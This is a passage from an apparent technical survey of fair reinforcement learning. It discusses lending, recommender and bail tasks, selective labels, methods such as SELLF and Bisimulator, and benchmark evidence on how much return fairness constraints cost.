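The bound is also largely uninformative for runs of realistic length. Yin and colleagues show loss and disparity falling over 2,000 iterations in a task with episodes of 100 steps. If each iteration is one episode, neither quantity can total more than 200,000, since neither can exceed 1 per step. The bound for such a run is about 447,000, even with a single feature and no hidden constants. With ten features, the bound would become informative only after about 10 million episodes. Yin and colleagues also had to train a neural network beforehand to find features that roughly satisfied the linearity assumption.

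#### Tests on simulated populations

In the simulations, qualified people become more common in a group when being qualified brings greater benefits than being unqualified. One population was synthetic, and the other used patterns from the Adult dataset of US census records. The baselines optimised only for the current step, minimising either average loss or the worst-off group's loss, alone or with disparity weighted equally.

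On the census-based population, Yin and colleagues started each method from the same 16 combinations of qualification rates. The reward was the share of people who were both qualified and accepted, and the fairness criterion was demographic parity. The short-sighted baselines drove the groups' qualification rates apart, while L-UCBFair and R-TD3 led both groups to high rates and had lower loss over 150 steps. In a synthetic population where higher acceptance rates discouraged people from becoming qualified, L-UCBFair gave up early reward to raise qualification rates. When the criterion was equal qualification rates, L-UCBFair and R-TD3 both moved the groups towards equality, and R-TD3 had the lower loss.

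These results support planning ahead more than they support either fairness mechanism. The reward does not count defaults, so accepting everyone would maximise it at any single step and also satisfy demographic parity. The main conflict is between early and late reward. A comparison of R-TD3 with plain TD3, under a reward that also counted correct refusals, isolates the fairness term better. R-TD3 reduced accumulated disparity faster but had a higher accumulated loss.

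### Aligning groups in a recommender system

Chi and colleagues pursue return parity with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action. Based on their bound on the return gap, they try to make the two groups visit more similar states.

Each group has its own feature extractor, a network that converts a user's history into a list of numbers. Both groups share the Q-network that turns these numbers into action values. Training alternates between improving the value estimates in the usual way and adjusting one extractor to make the two groups' features more alike. The measure of difference is either the Wasserstein distance or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares samples directly. The adjustment changes only the extractor of the group with the higher return, to limit harm to the other group.

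However, the features differ from the states in the bound. An extractor that turned every history into the same numbers would align the groups perfectly, but the system would then recommend the same items to everybody. The first training step works against this by requiring features that predict ratings.

The tests used about 1 million film ratings from MovieLens and more than 1 million book ratings from Book-Crossing. A simulator supplied each user's reaction to 32 recommendations, and the test users were new to the system. Groups were defined by gender or age for films and by age for books. Over five random seeds, more frequent alignment reduced both the satisfaction gap and total satisfaction in every setting. MMD gave more stable training than the Wasserstein distance, with slightly higher returns and slightly larger gaps. Whoever trains the system controls the trade-off through the frequency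 of alignment, so reaching a chosen budget takes trial and error, as with a fixed penalty.

### Changing the problem instead of the algorithm

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, leave the learning algorithm alone and change the rewards and observations it receives. They start from a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave under a policy. For a person in state $s_i$ from one group and a person in state $s_j$ from the other, the distance is

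$$d(i,j)=|R_i-R_j|+\gamma\,W_d\big(\text{next states of }i,\ \text{next states of }j\big)$$

where $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, using $d$ itself to measure how far apart states are. If two people's rewards differ by 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.9, the distance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. The difference between their expected returns can never exceed this distance, so a small distance implies return parity. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also call this demographic parity.

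Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' method, Bisimulator, repeats three steps. First, it learns a correction to the reward that makes rewards more equal for people at the same rank within their groups. Then it adjusts how observations change over time, for example by letting the credit score shown to the lender rise more after a repayment by someone in the disadvantaged group. The person's true probability of repayment stays the same. Finally, it trains a policy on the altered problem with ordinary PPO or DQN. They compare this to a regulator that changes a bank's incentives and lets the bank pursue profit.

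The theorem applies to the rewards and states used to compute the distance. Equal returns in the altered problem do not guarantee equal returns, or equal true positive rates, in the original one, so the evidence must come from experiments. The experiments covered the usual lending task, a version in which repayment also depends on a hidden trait, and college admissions where some applicants can pay to raise their test scores. The table gives average return and the gap in true positive rates over ten seeds.

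| Task | PPO | PPO with Bisimulator | ELBERT-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 3,869; 54 points | 3,583; 0 points | 3,636; 2 points |
| Lending, hidden trait | 2,013; 60 points | 2,116; 0 points | 2,111; 0 points |
| College admissions | 194; 78 points | 192; 0 points | 202; 8 points |

In the first task, Bisimulator closed the gap but reduced the return by 7%. In the second, it earned more than plain PPO, but plain DQN earned 2,131, so PPO had not found the most profitable policy. Correcting only the rewards worked about as well as changing both rewards and observations.

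Bisimulator had a true positive rate of 100% in both groups in all three tasks. A lender that cannot tell who will repay reaches 100% only by accepting almost everyone with a real chance of repaying. These tasks therefore do not show whether Bisimulator could find a fair policy where accepting almost everyone would be ruinous.

### Equal opportunity at every step

Deng and colleagues require equal true positive rates at every step and optimise over a table of probabilities called state–action frequencies. For each group, $\rho_h(x,y,a)$ is the probability that at step $h$ a person has score $x$ and qualification $y$ and receives decision $a$. Five scores, two qualifications, two decisions, eight steps and two groups give 320 variables.

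The expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The rule that the frequencies at one step must follow from those at the previous step is also linear. Equal opportunity gives quadratic constraints because it compares two ratios. A second requirement is also quadratic: because the lender doesn't know who will repay, it must accept the same share of qualified and unqualified people at each score. For example, suppose 10% of a group is qualified with a score of 3 and 5% is unqualified with the same score. If the lender accepts 60% of the people with that score, the accepted frequencies must be 0.06 for the qualified and 0.03 for the unqualified. This requirement makes the problem quadratic even under demographic parity.

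#### Learning the probabilities

The lender does not know the transition probabilities, so it estimates them by counting. The training data must show whether each person is qualified, including those the lender refuses. To encourage exploration, the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each state and action:

$$\min\Big\{2H,\ 2H\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(16SAHk^2/\eta)}{N}}\Big\}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $k$ is the episode, $N$ is the number of times the pair has occurred, and η is the permitted probability of failure. The bonus shrinks slowly. With eight steps, ten states, two actions and η = 0.05, a pair seen 10,000 times by episode 10,000 still has a bonus of about 1.2, more than the largest reward of 1 that the proof assumes.

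The algorithm also requires a minimum acceptance probability of $k^{-1/3}$ at every score in episode $k$, which is 50% at episode 8 and 10% at episode 1,000. The fairness limit is loose at first because errors in the estimated probabilities could otherwise rule out the truly best policy, and it tightens as data accumulate.

After an initial period, the shortfall in return and the average fairness gap in episode $k$ both shrink roughly as $k^{-1/3}$, so halving them takes about eight times as many episodes. Early policies can be unfair, unlike those produced by Satija and colleagues' method.

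The proof also needs two strong assumptions. The first is that every state can be reached from every other in a single step, so the lowest credit score can become the highest after one loan. The second is that the best fair policy gives both acceptance and refusal a minimum probability at every score. This excludes the most familiar lending rule, which accepts everyone above a threshold and refuses everyone below it.

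#### The FICO experiment

Deng and colleagues tested the method with American FICO credit scores, grouped into five levels, for white and Black borrowers. The initial scores and repayment rates came from the data, but they specified how scores change after a decision. Episodes had eight steps, and the algorithm updated its policy at episodes 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 262,144. The researchers ran each experiment five times and used 8,000 further episodes to evaluate each new policy.

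At a given return, the method had a smaller fairness violation than a fixed penalty on the squared gap, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Its results also varied less between runs.

The constraint itself may not explain this advantage. If a policy exactly maximises return minus a weighted sum of squared gaps, no other policy can have both a higher return and a smaller sum. The constrained method could therefore do better only because the frontier used average absolute gaps, because the estimated probabilities contained errors, or because the solver did not find the best penalised policy. The last explanation is plausible, since the problems are non-convex and Deng and colleagues gave the solver at most 300 seconds for each.

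The rewards also differed between the groups. For one group, a repaid loan earned 0.1 times the score and a default lost 0.9 times the score. For the other, a repaid loan earned 0.9 times the score and a default lost 0.1 times. The lender therefore broke even at a repayment probability of 90% in the first group and 10% in the second. Deng and colleagues chose these numbers to represent a lender that may be treating the groups irrationally and unfairly. Such a lender has a strong incentive to discriminate even between people with the same score and the same chance of repaying, so the return it loses under a fairness constraint is a poor guide to what a lender that values repayment equally in both groups would lose.

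## Equal opportunity when outcomes of rejected people are unseen

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of a candidate it turned down. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because they are observed only for accepted people. Most of the experiments described so far took the missing outcomes from the simulator, which a real lender cannot do. Demographic parity doesn't need them, since it compares only acceptance rates.

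### Why the measured gap is always zero

The simplest workaround is to compute true positive rates from accepted people alone. But the lender has, by definition, accepted all the qualified people among them, so the rate is always 1:

$$P(a_t=1\mid y_t=1,\ a_t=1,\ G=g)=1$$

In the earlier table of 200 applicants, the lender would see 60 people repay in group 1 and 30 in group 2. It had accepted all of them, so the measured acceptance rate among people who repay is 100% in both groups, and the measured gap is zero. The measured gap would still be zero if the lender refused all but one of group 2's qualified applicants.

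If Lagrangian PPO uses this gap as its cost, the violation is −ε at every update, so λ falls by ηε each time until it reaches zero. With a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 1, a multiplier that starts at 2.5 reaches zero after 50 updates and stays there, which leaves plain PPO. Holding λ at a high value would not help, because every policy has the same measured cost. A-PPO and ELBERT-PO also lose their fairness terms, because A-PPO applies its terms only when the gap exceeds the budget and ELBERT-PO multiplies its term by the gap, which is zero.

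Valdrighi and colleagues, who prove this result, show that two other criteria are also unsafe to measure on accepted people. A lender can appear to satisfy qualification parity by accepting people who repay at the same rate in both groups, regardless of how likely the rest of each group is to repay. Accuracy parity requires the same share of correct decisions in each group. A refusal is correct if the applicant would have defaulted, which we cannot tell from data on accepted people.

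### Learning about people the lender refuses

More data does not solve the problem if the lender always refuses the same people. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank that needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. The bank first lends to everyone above a set credit score, then fits a model to the repayments and bases its later decisions on that model. With initial thresholds of 650 or more, the later decisions were essentially useless, however many borrowers the bank observed. The paper also proves that some learning methods can never recover from an initial rule that is too strict, because they change their decisions only after an error appears in the data, and wrongly refused applicants never appear there.

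Hiring has the same difficulty. Li, Raymond and Bergman, in *Hiring as Exploration*, used recruiting data from a Fortune 500 firm to compare screening algorithms. Standard models improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. An algorithm that also explored, by selecting candidates whose predicted outcomes were uncertain, improved both hiring rates and diversity compared with the firm's existing practice.

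Kilbertus and colleagues propose exploring policies, which give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. The lender can then weight each accepted person by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the lender accepts everyone in group 2 with a high score and a random 10% of those with a low score, and records 40 repaid loans at high scores and 3 at low scores. Each of the 3 represents ten qualified applicants, so the lender estimates that group 2 had 70 qualified applicants, of whom it accepted 43, or 61%. The estimate is noisy, since it would be 70% with 2 repaid loans at low scores and 55% with 4.

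### Predicting the missing outcomes

Another option is to predict what refused applicants would have done. Credit scorers call this reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it to train scoring models on selected refused applicants as well as accepted ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that fairness measures in particular can be highly misleading when the people evaluated differ from those the model will judge.

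Valdrighi and colleagues work out how prediction errors distort the measured gap. They use the true outcome for accepted people and a predicted outcome for everyone else. The prediction changes the number of people who count as qualified but not the number of qualified people accepted. If $z_g$ is the true positive rate of group $g$, the measured rate is therefore

$$\tilde z_g=z_g\,(1-b_g),\qquad b_g=\frac{r_g\,e_g}{\tilde q_g}$$

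Here $r_g$ is the share of the group that the lender refuses, $e_g$ is the average error of the predictions for refused people, and $\tilde q_g$ is the share of the group counted as qualified after the predictions. The product $b_g$ is the overcount as a fraction of everyone counted as qualified.

In the table of 200 applicants, the lender refuses 64 people in group 2, of whom 10 would have repaid. If the predicted number is 20, group 2 appears to have 50 qualified members instead of 40. Then $b_2=0.2$ and the measured rate is 60% instead of 75%. If the predictions for group 1 are correct, the measured gap is 15 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

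Errors in the other direction hide unfairness. Suppose the lender accepts only 20 of the 40 qualified people in group 2, and the predictor identifies only 7 of the 20 it refuses. The measured rate is then 20/27, or 74%, so the gap appears to be 1 point when it is really 25. If the predictor predicts that every refused applicant will default, both groups get a rate of 100%, just as they do when only accepted applicants are counted. A policy trained on the measured gap can exploit these errors to shrink that gap without treating the groups more equally.

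Rearranging the formula gives a bound on the true gap:

$$|z_1-z_2|\le\frac{|\tilde z_1-\tilde z_2|+|b_1-b_2|}{1-b_1}$$

The true gap is therefore within the budget if the measured gap and the difference in overcounts are each at most $(1-v)\,\varepsilon/2$, where $v$ is the larger of the two overcounts. This splits the budget equally between the measured gap and prediction error. If the two groups have equal overcounts, the difference is zero, but the overcounts still lower the limit on the measured gap through $v$.

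These conditions are strict. With a budget of 5 points and perfect predictions for group 1, overcounting group 2's 40 qualified members by one person uses up the entire allowance for prediction error.

### SELLF

Valdrighi and colleagues turn this analysis into an algorithm called SELLF, which trains a policy and a predictor together. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the policy, predict an outcome for each refused applicant, and compute the gap from the true and predicted outcomes.
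2. Train the predictor on accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble people the policy tends to refuse.
3. Take clipped PPO steps with a penalty on the measured gap in the advantage and a second penalty that encourages exploration.

The advantage penalty is A-PPO's threshold term with half the budget, $\beta_1(|\tilde\Delta_t|-\varepsilon/2)_+$. As with A-PPO, it can directly influence the policy only if the gap includes the effect of the current decision. Valdrighi and colleagues appear to assume it does, because they switch to the next step's gap for qualification parity, where the current decision cannot affect the current gap.

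The second penalty is $\beta_2$ times

$$\sum_g\frac{r_g}{\tilde q_g}\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[w(x,g)^2\mid G=g\big],\qquad w(x,g)\propto\frac{1-\pi_K(x,g)}{1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}\big(1-\pi_k(x,g)\big)}$$

where $\pi_k(x,g)$ is the probability that the policy from round $k$ accepts a person with features $x$. The weight $w$ is large for people whom the current policy probably refuses and earlier policies almost never accepted. The penalty grows with the square of these weights, so it pushes the policy to accept some of these people, or to refuse fewer people overall.

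Pooling several policies keeps the weights small. If ten policies each have a 10% chance of accepting someone, the chance that at least one accepts them is 65%, and the ratio in the formula is 1.4, compared with 9 for a single policy. But this calculation assumes that all ten policies judge the same applicant. If each round judges new applicants, people with a 10% chance of acceptance appear in the pooled data only a tenth as often as equally common people who are always accepted, and the formula corrects for only a small part of this difference.

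Valdrighi and colleagues also prove that the true gap is within the budget with high probability if the conditions hold for an upper bound on the prediction error. That bound is too loose to give this guarantee in their own experiments, so the case for SELLF rests on the experimental results. In the lending task, even if training accepted all 250,000 or so applicants from each group, the bound's margin of error at 95% confidence would be at least about 0.14. If half of each group counts as qualified, the conditions could then hold only for a lender that refuses less than about 5% of applicants.

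### Lending results

The lending task uses ten credit score levels, with starting distributions for Black and white borrowers taken from FICO data. Nearly half of the Black borrowers start in the two lowest levels. A repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default loses 0.8, so the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps with a budget of 0.05, then ran the trained policy ten times for 10,000 steps. The table includes the two other main tasks, and each cell gives the true disparity, then the reward. "A-PPO with true labels" received the outcomes of refused applicants from the simulator.

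| Method | Lending (equal opportunity) | Recidivism (accuracy parity) | School admission (qualification parity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38; 1,625 | 0.09; 999 | 0.15; 1,220 |
| A-PPO | 0.37; 1,627 | 0.06; 839 | 0.14; 1,203 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41; 1,627 | 0.13; 1,000 | 0.18; 1,162 |
| ELBERT-PO | 0.30; 1,630 | 0.12; 758 | 0.18; 1,211 |
| A-PPO with true labels | 0.05; 1,157 | 0.08; 920 | 0.12; 1,069 |
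| SELLF | 0.03; 1,246 | 0.05; 991 | 0.12; 1,132 |
| SELLF, semi-stochastic | 0.05; 1,326 | 0.02; 956 | 0.14; 1,158 |

In lending, A-PPO, FOCOPS and ELBERT-PO earned about as much as plain PPO and far exceeded the budget, as one would expect if their measured gap was always zero. Tuning could not help A-PPO, because the researchers chose the setting with the highest reward among those whose measured gap was within the budget, and every setting qualifies if that gap is always zero.

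The rewards include the 1,000 that each agent starts with. In the paper's appendix, a policy that accepts nobody ends with exactly 1,000, which confirms this. In lending, PPO therefore earned 625, A-PPO with true labels earned 157 (75% less than PPO) and SELLF earned 246 (61% less). Calculated from the raw rewards, these reductions would be only 29% and 23%.

SELLF earned more than A-PPO with true labels, and the difference must come from the training method or its settings rather than from better information. Valdrighi and colleagues point to SELLF's higher acceptance rate, but A-PPO with true labels could in principle have learned the same policy. They trained each method only once, so the ten runs measure chance variation in deployment but not in training. PPO, A-PPO and ELBERT-PO had no usable fairness signal, yet their gaps ranged from 0.30 to 0.38, which suggests that training differences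 alone can matter.

The results also depend on the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. In one test, the measured gap fell within the budget only when $\beta_1$ was at least 5. In another, which used accuracy parity and 25 repetitions, the largest importance weight in the disadvantaged group rose above 150 without an exploration penalty. True disparity was lowest at $\beta_2 = 0.1$ and highest at $\beta_2 = 0.2$, because at 0.2 the policy accepted too many people who would default.

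### Recidivism and school admission

In the recidivism task, the policy grants or refuses bail using data from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts. It gains 0.1 if a released person does not reoffend and loses 0.9 if they do. No method made a profit. FOCOPS refused bail to everyone, so it kept its initial 1,000 but had an accuracy gap of 13 points, because the share of people who would reoffend differs between the groups. SELLF lost 9 and met the budget, while A-PPO with true labels lost 80 and missed it.

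When Valdrighi and colleagues used equal opportunity on the same task, FOCOPS again jailed everyone, so both groups had a true positive rate of zero and the disparity was zero. SELLF had a disparity of 0.04 and a reward of 999. Equal opportunity alone does not stop a policy from rejecting everyone, and in this task jailing everyone also gave the highest reward of any policy found.

The school admission task uses data from ENEM, a national exam in Brazil. The policy selects students for a preparatory course that improves their chances of passing. Every method missed the budget for qualification parity, which Valdrighi and colleagues attribute to students' qualifications depending mostly on their starting circumstances and on changes the policy does not control. SELLF and A-PPO with true labels tied for the lowest disparity, but SELLF earned 40% less than PPO.

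Equal opportunity was easier to achieve in this task. PPO had a disparity of 0.27, compared with 0.04 for SELLF and 0.05 for A-PPO with true labels. SELLF earned 24% less than PPO, and A-PPO with true labels earned 34% less. FOCOPS also had a disparity of 0.05 but lost no earnings, which is hard to explain if its measured gap was always zero. The paper's main text says that FOCOPS used accepted people only, but the appendix says that it used the gap with predicted labels.

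SELLF also exceeded the disparity budget in some of the additional lending tests. With accuracy parity, its disparity was 0.07 and rose during deployment. With qualification parity, every method, including the one with true labels, had a disparity of 0.42. People with the lowest scores are more likely to default than repay, so lending to them lowers their scores further.

SELLF took about twice as long to train as PPO in most tasks. The table gives training times in minutes.

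| Method | Lending | Recidivism | School admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.3 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
| A-PPO | 7.8 | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| FOCOPS | 10.7 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| ELBERT-PO | 13.7 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| SELLF | 15.8 | 16.8 | 22.4 |

### When some applicants have no chance

SELLF's theory assumes overlap, meaning that everyone who might be refused also had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. Without overlap, the lender has no outcomes for some kinds of people, and weighting the data it does have cannot make up for the missing outcomes. An ordinary credit threshold violates this assumption because applicants below it have no chance of acceptance.

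The semi-stochastic version of SELLF tests a mild violation. It refuses anyone whose acceptance probability is below 25% and decides randomly for everyone else, using the policy's own probabilities. In lending, it stayed at the budget and earned 48% less than PPO. This was a smaller loss than ordinary SELLF's, presumably because it made fewer very risky loans. The result is encouraging, but the policy still decided at random for many applicants.

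Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, acknowledge that SELLF cannot handle decisions made with thresholds. Their alternative assumes that the probability of repayment changes by at most a known amount per point of credit score. If that amount is 15 percentage points and accepted people with a certain score repay 70% of the time, people one point lower are assumed to repay between 55% and 85% of the time. The method then trains a model against a worst-case estimate within such ranges.

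In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closest to a model trained with all the labels. But the simulation's fairness criterion was demographic parity, which needs no labels, so it did not test equal opportunity. The same kind of range could at least show how uncertain a true positive rate is. If the 64 refused members of group 2 each have a repayment probability between 5% and 25%, we would expect between 3 and 16 of them to repay, so the group's true positive rate could be from about 65% to 90%.

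The ranges are valid only if the assumed limit on the change in repayment probability is correct, and a lender with a fixed threshold cannot check this from its own borrowers. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the limit from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, which again requires exploration.

### The cost of exploring on real people

*Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) shows how much exploration equal opportunity requires when applicants' circumstances do not change. Its algorithm first accepts everybody, which is fair to both groups by definition, and then uses only rules that the collected data show to be nearly fair. Over $T$ applicants, it makes on the order of $T^{2\alpha}$ more errors than the best fair rule, and its fairness gap exceeds the target by at most about $T^{-\alpha}$. The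 user chooses $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 1/2, and no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in general.

For a million applicants, ignoring constants, $\alpha=1/4$ gives about 1,000 extra errors and an excess gap of 3 points, while $\alpha=1/3$ gives about 10,000 extra errors and an excess gap of 1 point. These errors are a small share of the decisions, but each one affects someone. If a lender accepted 1,000 people like those in the earlier table, 400 would default. With a gain of 1 per repaid loan and a loss of 4 per default, the lender would have a net loss of 1,000, and the 400 borrowers would have damaged credit records.

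SELLF's reported rewards cover only the 10,000 steps after training, so they leave out the cost of decisions made during training. A real lender that trained the same way would first make 500,000 decisions with unfinished policies.

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, point out that randomness may also lead to different decisions for two similar applicants, which could breach European non-discrimination law in some circumstances. A policy that is fair on average may still harm identifiable people while it explores, and customers may object to a decision that depends on chance. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by coin flip. They suggest that a lender accept everyone predicted to repay and randomise only among the others, although some people predicted to default will still get loans.

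*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) provides some evidence from real borrowers. The researchers worked with a South African lender that instructed its loan officers, by computer, to approve randomly selected applicants they had narrowly rejected. Officers complied in only 53% of cases because their pay encouraged them to avoid risk. The standard loan lasted four months at an annual interest rate of 200%. Six to twelve months later, applicants selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, but they reported more depression and stress. The extra loans appeared profitable, though less so than the lender's usual ones.

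Exploration therefore need not harm either side, even on expensive loans. But the lender did not tell applicants that the decision was partly random, and it excluded those its officers considered clearly uncreditworthy. A lender that explored this way would still not know how many of the excluded applicants would have repaid, so it could not compute the true positive rate for all its applicants.

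## What the benchmarks report about lost return

A simulator supplies outcomes even for refused applicants, so researchers can measure the true gap between groups and how much return a method loses in closing it. The first tests on the three shared tasks suggested that fairness reduces return only slightly and sometimes increases it. In a 2026 retest with stricter lending terms, Valdrighi and colleagues found much larger losses.

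### First results for lending

Yu and colleagues compared plain PPO, which they call G-PPO, with R-PPO, A-PPO, CPO and several hand-written rules. They evaluated each method over 10 trials in lending and attention, and 200 in vaccination. They published curves but no table of results, so their findings are mostly rankings.

In lending, R-PPO and A-PPO earned more than plain PPO. A-PPO also earned more than a hand-written equal-opportunity rule, even though that rule had access to the score distributions and exact repayment probabilities. The hand-written rule had the smallest gap between groups. CPO was also among the fairest methods, but it made no profit. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences in earnings to the number of loans, since methods that lent more tended to earn more.

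*Equal Long-Term Benefit Rate* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports that ELBERT-PO reduced the gap in true positive rates to 0.02. This was 87.5% below the gap for plain PPO and more than 75% below those for R-PPO and A-PPO, so the gap must have been about 0.16 for plain PPO and above 0.08 for the other two. ELBERT-PO still earned a high reward, and increasing its penalty weight raised the reward further.

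In a later lending test by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, however, ELBERT-PO narrowed the gap from 54 points to 2 and earned 6% less than plain PPO. Whether ELBERT-PO raises or lowers return therefore depends on the version of the task and how the baseline was trained.

### First results for attention and vaccination

In the basic attention task, with five sites, Yu and colleagues found that R-PPO and A-PPO scored about the same, and both scored higher than plain PPO, which was the least fair method. CPO pushed the incident rates to zero early in the run, which an inspector would normally want, but it scored poorly because the reward in this version counts discovered incidents. Xu and colleagues later used a reward that only subtracts missed incidents, so a policy that eliminated all incidents would get the highest possible score.

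With ten sites, A-PPO scored clearly higher than R-PPO, and both beat plain PPO. CPO was ahead of A-PPO early in the run, and the two were about equally fair. A-PPO's main advantage over CPO in this task was that it trained two to three times faster.

When Xu and colleagues repeated the five-site task, plain PPO had a gap of only about 0.05, and every method ended with nearly the same gap. They concluded that the task was too easy to distinguish the methods, and built a harder one with 30 units of attention instead of 6, which raises the number of ways to divide all the units among five sites from 210 to 46,376. In the harder task, the sites with the most incidents also respond least to attention. ELBERT-PO had both the smallest gap and the highest reward on this task. A larger penalty weight slowed its learning but slightly raised its final reward.

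On the vaccination task, Yu and colleagues found that R-PPO and A-PPO had the highest scores and the smallest gaps. CPO had the lowest score, although it was again among the fairest methods. Xu and colleagues found almost the same small gap for R-PPO, A-PPO and ELBERT-PO on the original task, so they made this task harder too by making recovered people susceptible again with a probability of 0.2 per step. Immunity therefore lasted about five steps on average. On this harder version, ELBERT-PO reduced the gap to 0.01 and earned the same reward as plain PPO. R-PPO reached the same gap with a much lower reward, and A-PPO kept a relatively large gap.

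The vaccination measure divides doses by new infections, so a policy can look fairer by letting the disease spread. This may explain how a policy can be fair and still perform badly. Suppose each community receives 5 doses, and 5 people fall ill in one and 10 in the other. The ratios are 1 and 0.5, a gap of 0.5. If 5 more people fall ill in each community, the ratios drop to 0.5 and 0.33, and the gap shrinks to 0.17.

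### How a constraint can appear to raise return

Since a constraint cannot raise the best attainable return, the reported gains must come from how the researchers trained or scored the policies.

Scoring explains part of the result in the attention task. Yu and colleagues say they expected plain PPO to do worse because the evaluation score includes the fairness term. They trained R-PPO with a weight of 10 on the excess gap. If the evaluation used the same weight, a gap 30 points above the threshold would subtract 3 from a reward that cannot exceed 6 per step. Their account of the vaccination task suggests that its score also included fairness. Neither result shows that a fairness constraint helps an inspector find more incidents or keeps more people healthy.

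This cannot explain the lending result, because Yu and colleagues compared the bank's cash. The most likely explanation is that plain PPO did not find the most profitable policy. The methods that earned more made more loans, and nothing prevented plain PPO from making those loans too. The hidden-trait lending task of Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues is a clearer example of this, because plain DQN earned more than both plain PPO and the fairness methods.

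A fairness penalty can also help an agent find a better policy. In the harder attention task of Xu and colleagues, ignoring the site with the fastest-growing incident rate for one step raises that rate by 2. Reversing the increase takes 50 units of attention, because each unit lowers the rate by only 0.04. Most of the harm from ignoring the site appears in later rewards, but its discovery ratio starts to fall at once. A penalty on the gap in discovery ratios therefore pushes the policy early on to visit every site. This would fit the finding that larger penalties slowed learning but led to slightly higher final rewards.

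Training may also use a different objective from the one reported. Suppose a loan loses 1 today but produces 1.5 of extra profit 20 steps later. At $\gamma=0.95$, the later profit is worth 0.54 today, so a lender that maximises discounted return refuses the loan. Granting it would add 0.5 to the lender's final cash, which is not discounted. A constraint that forces the lender to grant such loans would lower the discounted return but raise the final cash.

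Small gains can also come from chance or the choice of settings. In the retest by Valdrighi and colleagues, ELBERT-PO earned 630 in lending and plain PPO earned 625. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs, the standard error of the difference is about 6, so the two returns are statistically indistinguishable. They also tried seven penalty weights for ELBERT-PO and twelve combinations of settings for A-PPO, whereas plain PPO had no fairness settings to tune. If twelve settings differ only by chance, the best result is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean.

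Researchers could tell these explanations apart by removing the penalty and continuing to train the more profitable constrained policy. If the policy kept or increased its profit, the original baseline had stopped at a worse policy.

### The price of fairness in one round

Theory avoids these problems by comparing true optima. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define the price of fairness as

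$$\text{PoF}=\max_I\left(1-\frac{\text{Fair-OPT}(I)}{\text{OPT}(I)}\right)$$

An instance $I$ is a complete lending problem, including the groups' score distributions, the repayment probabilities and the gains and losses from each loan. $\text{OPT}(I)$ is the highest possible profit, and $\text{Fair-OPT}(I)$ is the highest possible profit within the fairness limit. If these are 100 and 80, the limit reduces the best profit by 20%. The price of fairness is the largest such percentage loss over all instances, and it cannot be negative.

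The fairness limit in this theory requires the groups' mean scores to differ by at most $\alpha$ after lending, whereas equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. The results therefore show why a long-term fairness goal can greatly reduce return, but they do not bound the return lost by enforcing equal opportunity.

Jabbari and Wang use the one-round lending model of Liu and colleagues. They assume that people with higher scores are more likely to repay, and that the lender needs at least as high a repayment probability as the borrower to break even. They call applicants "investment candidates" if lending to them raises their scores on average but loses the lender money, as with those between 67% and 80% in the earlier example.

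The most profitable policy for a single round lends to everyone above the lender's break-even point. If any policies meet the fairness limit, one of the most profitable among them uses a separate threshold for each group, with a random choice at the threshold if necessary.

Capping the gap between two groups' mean credit scores can greatly reduce a lender's profit. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.50 and always repays, and everyone in group 2 has a score of 0.49 and repays half the time. When a borrower repays, the lender gains 1 and the borrower's score rises by 0.4. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses 1 and the score falls by 0.4. Loans to group 2 therefore produce no average profit and no average change in score. If the lender accepts a fraction $a$ of group 1, the gap between the means becomes $0.01+0.4a$. If the gap can be at most $\alpha=0.05$,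 the lender can accept only 10% of group 1 and loses 90% of its profit, although group 2 gains nothing.

Jabbari and Wang use a similar example to prove that the fraction of return lost is at least $1-O(\alpha)$, so it approaches 100% as the limit $\alpha$ approaches zero. The constants printed in their proof change scores by a full point, which leaves no room on a scale from 0 to 1, but smaller changes, as in the example above, give the same kind of bound.

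They also state that the loss in return can be this large when the two groups are almost identical, but this is true only if the fairness limit is smaller than the difference between the groups. Suppose that moving 1% of the people in one group to different scores would make the two score distributions identical. If the lender uses the same rule for both groups, the groups' mean scores after lending can differ by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most profitable one-round policy uses the same rule for both groups, so a fairness limit of 0.01 or more does not reduce return.

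Jabbari and Wang show that the lender keeps some of its profit under the fairness limit if two conditions hold. Profitable applicants in group 2 must offer at least a fraction $q$ of the profit available from those in group 1. Lending to them, perhaps with some inexpensive investment candidates, must also raise group 2's mean enough to meet the limit. The share of profit lost is then at most $1-q/4$, where $q$ is below one-half. Even with $q$ close to one-half, the bound guarantees the lender only about an eighth of its unconstrained profit, so it does not show that the loss is small.

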